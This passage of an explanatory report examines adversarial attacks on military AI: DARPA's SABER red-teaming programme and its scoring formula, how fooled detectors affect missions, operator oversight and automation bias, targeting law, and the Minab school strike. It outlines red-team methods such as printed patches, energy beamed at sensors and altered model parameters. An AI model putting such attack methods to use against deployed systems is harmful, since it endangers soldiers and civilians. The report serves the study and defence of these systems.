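Retraining on the violations PSO found removed the most faults but doubled the network's error on real flights, while retraining on the genetic algorithm's much smaller set reduced that error. The search that exposes the most failures may therefore not supply the best training data. The engineers who took part argued that a consistent model with an error of 1 degree can be more useful than an inconsistent one with an error of half a degree. On the wing network, retraining on PSO's violations removed 99.9 per cent of them, while the error rose by 8 per cent at one sensor and fell by 9 per cent at the other.

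These repair rates are probably too favourable, because the researchers tested the retrained networks only on violations that the searches had found in the original ones. They did not run a new search on the retrained networks, so the rates do not account for attacks designed against them.

The same approach could work for military models when testers don't know the right output but agree on which way it should change. For example, in clear air, a detector's confidence that an object is a truck should not drop sharply as the drone gets a little closer. Testers also have to check the rules themselves, since this one fails once the truck no longer fits in the picture. The rules also need a tolerance for noise. Early versions of the aircraft test had none and reported many violations that were too small to matter.

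### What American guidance covers

The Pentagon already has a procedure for testing whether its systems can withstand hackers. Bastian takes six phases from its cybersecurity test guidebook of February 2020 and compares them with what existed for AI:

| Phase | In cybersecurity | For AI, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Understand the security requirements | In concept only |
| 2 | Describe the points of attack | In concept only |
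| 3 | Look for weaknesses together with the developers | Isolated efforts |
| 4 | Attack the system during development | Nothing |
| 5 | Look for weaknesses and try to break in, with the operators' cooperation | Nothing |
| 6 | Attack the system as an enemy would | Nothing |

Bastian adds that no Pentagon organisation had proper guidelines for certifying and using AI red teams, and that there was no test ground for attacks that combine physical, cyber and digital methods. He was making the case for a new programme, so he had reason to describe the gap as wide. The Pentagon's AI office already had Armory and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, but those are mainly for attacking a model, and the last phases in the table require attacking a whole system in realistic use.

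A red team can't replace ordinary testing. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which views red teaming as one part of the wider testing and evaluation of an AI system. The paper recommends that red teams also look at effects that appear only after people have used a system for some time, such as changes in their behaviour. These effects would be hard to detect in a one-week exercise.

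*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues that AI red teaming should grow out of cyber red teaming. Cyber teams already know how to imitate realistic enemies, agree formal rules of engagement, and make their tests repeatable. AI systems differ in that they often contain faults nobody can patch. A software company can usually fix a flaw before publishing it, but the details of a detector's blind spot might help an enemy for as long as the detector stays in service, so an army has more reason to keep them secret.

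### SABER: first a vehicle, then a drone

SABER is meant to supply the missing phases. DARPA's *SABER* page describes the operational security risks of battlefield AI as largely unknown. By DARPA's account, the means of testing these systems in operational settings barely existed, so the lack of any practical demonstration there, mentioned earlier, was not evidence of safety.

The programme lasts 24 months and consists mainly of two nine-month exercises. Each exercise has four experiments, which last about a week each.

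| | Exercise 1 | Exercise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| System | Autonomous ground vehicle | Autonomous drone with rotors |
| Task | Cross terrain to a goal | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, perhaps thermal |
| Directions of approach | Predictable paths | Any |
| Main measure | Average speed | Share of missions completed |

Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. The vehicle may come from RACER, DARPA's programme for fast off-road driving, which a bidder mentioned in a question to DARPA. DARPA held the last RACER experiment at Fort Irwin in California. The drone uses AI to finish its mission when electronic warfare cuts the link to its operator.

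The red team may combine physical, adversarial-AI, cyber and electronic methods, and use them at any of the eight points of attack described earlier. For example, it might print a patch on glare-resistant material, or beam energy at a sensor to corrupt its data. SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* quotes Bastian as saying that work on AI security has been "overly focused on the model".

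Whatever the method, the attack has to work through the AI. Hackers are allowed to alter the model's parameters so that the vehicle steers the wrong way, but they can't take over the steering directly. This rule keeps the exercise from turning into an ordinary cyber test. It also means the results won't show whether an enemy would attack the AI at all if the steering were easier to reach.

The plan follows several of the steps above. The first experiment in each exercise uses only existing tools and serves as a baseline. The announcement also states that the team will receive no passwords, planted backdoors or model parameters in advance. However, DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) promises experiments with white-box, grey-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access, the last apparently meaning no access.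 If DARPA compares these levels on the same vehicle, it could measure how much protection secrecy provides, which hardly any published field test has done.

DARPA's other answers to bidders add details that make the exercises more realistic. The team has to deal with several sensors. DARPA will also examine how easy the attacks are to notice and take into account the decisions of a person supervising the system.

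DARPA's SABER programme does not include improving the defences, although the red team will share what it learns with the developers. The scores could therefore rise simply because the red team gets to know a target that hardly changes, whereas an army at war would adapt its defences. SABER also excludes generative AI, so it won't test the language models that now help to summarise intelligence and rank targets.

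Average speed is also an imperfect measure of harm. A vehicle that slows down because its camera shows something odd may be behaving sensibly. An attack that steers a vehicle into a ditch at full speed would not lower its average speed until it crashed.

### How SABER scores an attack

Bastian defines the effectiveness of the red team as

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance with the attack divided by its performance without it, so a lower $P$ means more damage. $T$ is the time needed to prepare and deliver the attack, and $C$ is the cost, including computing. DARPA will scale both $T$ and $C$ to between 0 and 1 after the baseline experiment. The weights $\theta$ add to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the setting. A higher $R$ means a more effective team.

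Suppose all three weights are one third, and an attack slows a vehicle from 5 metres per second to 3. Then $P$ is 3/5, or 0.6. If $T$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 0.3, the average is 0.467 and $R$ is 2.14. The programme aims to raise the baseline score by 10 per cent in the second experiment, 20 per cent in the third and 40 per cent in the fourth. A 40 per cent increase would raise a baseline of 2.14 to 3.0.

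There are very different ways to get there. The right-hand column shows the scores when $P$ has a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each:

| Attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$, equal weights | $R$, mostly damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: slowed to 3 m/s | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2.14 | 1.79 |
| Slowed to 2 m/s, faster and cheaper | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.63 |
| Slowed to 3 m/s, in half the time at half the cost | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 3.0 | 1.92 |
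| Slowed to 4.75 m/s, almost at once and for free | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.31 |

With equal weights, a nearly useless attack that takes no effort scores as well as one that cuts the vehicle's speed by more than half. With most of the weight on damage, the weak attack scores well below the baseline. DARPA wants the score to show trade-offs between damage, time and cost, and a quick, cheap attack can matter in war. But a rise of 40 per cent means little unless DARPA also publishes $P$, $T$ and $C$ separately.

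The weights may change between exercises, and DARPA will rescale time and cost for each one. A score of 3.0 for the drone and 2.5 for the vehicle would therefore not show that the drone was easier to attack.

For the drone, the documents also disagree about $P$. The announcement divides performance with the attack by performance without it, which for missions means one success rate divided by another. In his slides, Bastian instead sets the mission *failure* rate over the mission success rate. Suppose the drone completes 80 per cent of its missions when nobody attacks it, and $T$ and $C$ are again 0.5 and 0.3 with equal weights:

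| Missions completed under attack (%) | $P$, announcement | $R$ | $P$, slides | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.5 | 2.31 | 0.75 | 1.94 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 2.86 | 1.0 | 1.67 |

Under the slides' definition, the score falls as the attack gets better. If every mission failed, $P$ would be 1.25, but the announcement requires it to be between 0 and 1. The slides' entry is most likely a mistake, and the announcement's definition is the one that makes sense.

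The slides also describe $1/R$ as a proxy for operational security risk. Since $1/R$ shrinks as attacks improve, a low value would have to mean high risk, and readers could easily assume the opposite.

### Contracts, but no public results

DARPA expected to start Bastian's programme in November 2025, but the known contracts came later. The award notice dates the contract with BAE Systems to 1 February 2026. *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026) reports that this contract is worth $3.9 million and that Lockheed Martin has another worth $4.7 million. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests. The three contracts total $12.6 million.

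If the schedule runs from the BAE contract, the vehicle exercise began around June 2026 and will end around February 2027, and the drone exercise will then run until about November 2027. If it runs from Kitware's contract, each date is about three months later. As of early December 2026, DARPA and the contractors do not appear to have published any results. They may never publish the most useful ones, because participants need a Secret clearance and DARPA has to approve any publication in advance.

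## What does a fooled model mean for an operation?

The harm from a fooled model depends on how many images the software sees, who checks the result, and what the weapon would hit if nobody checked. An attack that rarely succeeds can therefore be disastrous, while one that succeeds on most images may do an army little harm. Grave errors can also happen without an attack. There is no public evidence that anyone had fooled a model before an American missile hit an Iranian school in February 2026, though many people blamed AI.

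### From frames to missions

Suppose a patch cuts the share of frames in which a drone's software detects a truck from 90 to 30 per cent, and the software reports a truck after at least 3 detections in 10 frames. It practically always reports a plain truck. If the frames are independent, the chance that it reports the patched one is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{10}{k}\,0.3^k\,0.7^{10-k} = 1 - (0.028 + 0.121 + 0.233) \approx 0.62$$

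The patch hides the truck in 70 per cent of frames but on only 38 per cent of passes.

Now suppose the patch works in every frame of a pass or in none. The detector finds the truck in every frame on 30 per cent of passes and in no frame on the rest. The detection rate per frame is still 30 per cent, but the software now reports the truck on only 30 per cent of passes. The middle column below shows a mixed case, in which the detector finds the truck in 50 per cent of frames on half the passes and in 10 per cent on the other half.

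| Detections needed in 10 frames | Reported, independent frames (%) | Reported, mixed case (%) | Reported, all or nothing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97 | 83 | 30 |
| 3 | 62 | 51 | 30 |
| 5 | 15 | 31 | 30 |

Misses that come in runs help the attacker when the rule is lenient and hurt when it is strict.

When the pass is short, real data probably resemble the all-or-nothing case. Ten frames at 30 frames a second take a third of a second, and a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers only 10 metres in that time. The light and the angle barely change, and in the tests described earlier, those conditions decided whether a patch worked. The same printed roof patch worked well in one car-park trial and poorly in another. Ten frames spread over a full circle around the truck would be closer to independent.

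What a crew should do next depends on which case applies. If frames are independent, a second pass raises the chance of a report from 62 to 85 per cent. In the all-or-nothing case, repeating the same approach does not improve the chance, but approaching from a new direction might raise it from 30 to 51 per cent.

A mission can also fail after the detector reports a truck. If the operator confirms 90 per cent of reported trucks and half of the drones sent against confirmed trucks succeed, 55 per cent of missions against plain trucks fail. Against patched trucks, the failure rate is 72 per cent with independent frames and 86.5 per cent in the all-or-nothing case. A patch that defeats the detector in 70 per cent of frames therefore adds 17 or 31.5 percentage points to the failure rate, and fewer if a scout or another sensor finds the truck anyway.

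### What each kind of failure costs

**A missed target** can carry on with its task, so a supply truck delivers its load and a missile launcher may fire. An adversary may need no computing to cause a miss. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a DARPA test in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree.

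**Firing at a false target** wastes a weapon and time, and may reveal where the shooter is. When real targets are rare, even a low false-alarm rate produces more false targets than real ones. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 vehicles on a road are military, and a detector finds 9 of them but also marks 2 per cent of the others. It marks about 29 vehicles, of which 9 are military. If an enemy raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent, the detector marks about 59 vehicles, of which still only 9 are military. The false target may also be a friendly unit. *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems* (Saltini, 2024) lists this among the catastrophic results of poisoned training data.

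**Mistaking a civilian object for a military one** can be the same error inside the model, but it kills people who have no part in the fighting. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense because a weapon used on the wrong target is wasted.

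**Loss of trust** can lead a crew to switch the system off and miss everything it would have found. According to Pentagon figures from 2024, quoted by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent of the time in bad conditions. Software with a lower detection rate can still find more than an analyst if it examines many more images, though a crew might reasonably prefer the analyst. Suppose the analyst examines 100 images an hour, the software examines 10,000, and one image in 100 shows a vehicle. If those percentages are detection rates, the analyst finds fewer than one vehicle an hour and the software finds 60. The software would still find 30 if an attack halved its rate, so switching it off would do more damage than the attack.

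This assumes that somebody can deal with the false alarms. If the software wrongly marks 1 per cent of the empty images, it adds 99 false vehicles an hour to the 60 real ones, too many for one analyst to check. Crews may also have good reason to doubt the software. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, says automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are all camouflaged (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*).

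### When does an operator catch the error?

Most adversarial inputs hardly affect people. David Danks, a philosopher writing in IEEE Spectrum, points out that a person still sees a turtle when a classifier labels it a rifle, so he recommends keeping people involved wherever possible. But the person has to see the image to catch the error. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, notes that when a classifier reports a tank, an operator can check the sensor data.

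An operator's check catches false targets much better than missed ones. An operator who looks only at what the software marks will never see a truck it missed. A good decoy may fool the operator too.

People can also trust a label over better evidence. In 1988 the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes marked an Iranian airliner with a fighter jet icon. Crootof writes that the crew had contradictory data, yet they shot the aircraft down and killed 290 people. Nobody had designed an input to deceive the system. Crootof blames *automation bias*, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusions even when the person's job is to correct them.

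Speed makes checking harder. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude, running inside the Maven Smart System, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. Pfaff's monograph cites a report that AI let the fire support staff of one American corps do with 20 people what had taken significantly more in Iraq. If 20 people split 1,000 targets over a 12-hour shift, each person would have about 14 minutes per target. That is enough time to look at a picture, but perhaps not to compare it with older ones and search for other records of the site.

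Pressure to approve targets quickly may grow as a war goes on. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots*, a former senior military official says that after about two weeks the prepared target list runs down and commanders demand new targets. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) cites media investigations that found Israeli forces had not sufficiently corroborated AI-recommended targets in Gaza, partly because analysts were under pressure to approve them quickly.

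Washington Technology also describes experiments on chatbot users, in which Wharton researchers found that people spent less and less time checking a language model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong. It is uncertain how far this applies to an officer checking a picture of a tank. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) warn in *Stop Saying "AI"* that criticisms of one military AI system do not always carry over to others. The Wharton finding seems most relevant to language models that summarise intelligence, since their answers are harder to check at a glance.

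The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues go further and argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, adopts this argument. Some invented figures show when it would hold:

| | Model wrong, ordinary use (%) | Errors the operator catches (%) | Errors that get through, ordinary use (%) | Errors that get through if an enemy makes the model wrong 30% of the time (%) |
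|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, alert operator | 10 | 80 | 2 | 6 |
| Better model, inattentive operator | 1 | 10 | 0.9 | 27 |

In ordinary use the better model still lets fewer errors through, so the operator's inattention alone does not make it more dangerous. Under attack it does far worse, because the operator has learned not to check its output. A sudden rise in false targets might prompt the operator to start checking again, but a rise in missed targets might not. An army could measure how many errors the operator catches by occasionally slipping known ones into the queue.

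### Systems that feed one another

Danks also asks what happens when military AI systems react to each other, as automated traders have done in stock-market "flash crashes". Suppose one side's software mistakes a patterned roof for a missile launcher and sends drones to investigate. The other side's software reports approaching drones, so its commanders move their real launchers. The first side then correctly detects launchers on the move, which seems to confirm the original false detection.

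The comparison with markets is imperfect, because automated traders act within moments while commanders can stop and ask for another image. Danks's main concern is that commanders can make sensible decisions based on a false picture of the situation. Surveillance produces far more data than people can examine, so AI increasingly builds the picture commanders use, without human supervision. Some sensors analyse data on board and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when somebody wants to check it. An enemy who corrupts this picture doesn't need to attack the weapon or the decision. Danks takes nuclear weapons as the extreme case, and Saltini similarly warns that a false picture of an imminent threat could lead to escalation.

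Danks considers making AI explain its conclusions, but thinks this may limit performance and that people may lack time to read the explanations. Saving a small picture with each detection would be a less demanding partial solution. A thousand pictures of 100 kilobytes each take up 100 megabytes. The pictures would expose bizarre errors, such as a turtle reported as a rifle, but not a truck reported as empty road, because without a detection no picture would be saved.

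Danks argues that such bizarre errors set adversarial attacks apart from ordinary deception. They should also be the easiest errors to notice, if someone sees the image. A plausible error, such as mistaking a well-placed decoy for the real thing, may do more harm because nobody has a reason to check it.

Saltini recommends that armed forces keep the ability to return to manual control. That requires people who can still do the work. Pfaff warns that cognitive skills decay when machines take over a task, and a staff of 20 could not suddenly do by hand what once took many more people.

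Pfaff proposes judging the whole arrangement of people and machines by how well it *fits* its surroundings, instead of judging the model by its reliability. At each decision cycle, staff would ask whether the system presents relevant information clearly, whether its explanations are plausible, and whether it revises them in response to feedback. This could help reveal an attack. If software that found 40 trucks on a road yesterday finds none today, staff should consider both that the trucks may have left and that the software may have been fooled.

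The approach has weaknesses. Pfaff considers reliability a good enough standard for classifiers that identify vehicles, because people can check and retrain them. But reliability means performance under expected conditions, and an enemy chooses conditions that the developers did not expect. Pfaff also compares trust in a system to a predator's trust in its senses, which only need to be good enough for it to catch the prey it needs. That standard may be fair for missed trucks, but it is a poor one for civilian buildings, because people learn of the mistake only after the strike.

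### What does the law require?

The most relevant legal rules are Articles 36 and 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own rules.

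Neither article mentions adversarial inputs, and a known weakness does not by itself make a weapon unlawful. But the system's expected use includes enemies trying to fool it, so a serious review should consider such attacks. A patch that makes a detector miss a tank raises little legal difficulty compared with a pattern that makes it select a bus. Average precision does not distinguish between these errors, so reviewers would need to know how often adversarial attacks make the system select civilian objects. They could then restrict where it may operate. They would also have to review the system again after any retraining that changes that rate.

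Decision-support software may not undergo a weapons review because it isn't a weapon, so more depends on the duty to verify targets. How much verification is feasible depends on the time available. If planners know that a roof pattern can fool their detector and could get a second picture within ten minutes, a strike based only on the detector's output would be hard to justify. Further checks may be impossible during a drone's last 500 metres, so the operator has to verify the target before releasing control. Enemy misconduct, such as disguising civilian trucks as military ones, does not remove the attacker's duty to verify targets and take other precautions.

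The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior leaders to review whether a weapon allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center notes that broader human decisions about where and how to use the weapon may satisfy this standard. It adds that the Pentagon has halved the staff of the office that oversees much of the testing. Michigan Public (2026) reports a 90 per cent cut to the teams that help commanders verify that targets are military and draw up no-strike lists. According to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026), the Pentagon's own watchdog found that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures to reduce civilian harm.

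Crootof explains that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime error unless they acted wilfully, and that neither international nor domestic law gives the victims of an accident a remedy. An army that deploys a detector with known weaknesses may therefore face few legal consequences when the detector fails.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab. Iranian officials say more than 175 children and teachers died, and other counts are somewhat lower. The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

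The Pentagon does not appear to have published any findings as of early December. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial internal investigation found US forces likely responsible, and that the officials who prepared the target appeared to have used outdated intelligence. In July the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. President Trump had said he did not think the missile was American. In October Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold its report until after the November elections. More detailed accounts rely largely on unnamed officials.

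By those accounts, the building had once been correctly listed as military. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the entry. A further check of the underlying intelligence was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

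Accounts differ on the role of AI. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited sources who said human analysts had made the error, and officials quoted by Gizmodo called AI an "unlikely" cause. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had found over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and old imagery. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of those reports, some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Its maker, Palantir, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in intelligence.

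These accounts can both be true, because wrongly expecting software to catch an error is different from the software making one:

| Possible cause | What would have happened | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Software read a current picture of the school as a military building | None |
| Stale data | A correct label became wrong and nobody changed it | Several reports citing officials |
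| Over-reliance | Staff assumed that Maven would notice the old data | Press reports of the investigators' findings |
| Deliberate deception | Somebody altered the site, an image or a database to draw the strike | None |

A rule against approving a fixed target without a recent picture might have helped against stale data, whereas adversarial training or a patch detector would not have. Joseph Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails*, published by Just Security, treats the strike as a question of verification. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Orenstein argues that failing to obtain current, verified intelligence before striking a fixed site was itself a breach of Article 57. The Americans could readily observe the site, so lack of time is hard to accept as an excuse for using old data.

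AI may still have made an old weakness more dangerous. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures. If the database entries for 1 per cent of the campaign's 13,000 targets had been out of date, 130 targets would have been wrong. Judging by Minab, at least one entry was probably out of date, but the rate cannot be estimated from a single case.

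Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps and refer any mismatch to a person. Albergotti thinks an internet search could have prevented the strike, and the school was easy enough to find online. But as a general safeguard, this check would rely on data that an enemy can edit. Iran could list a barracks as a kindergarten, and a reviewer with 14 minutes would have to decide which record to believe.
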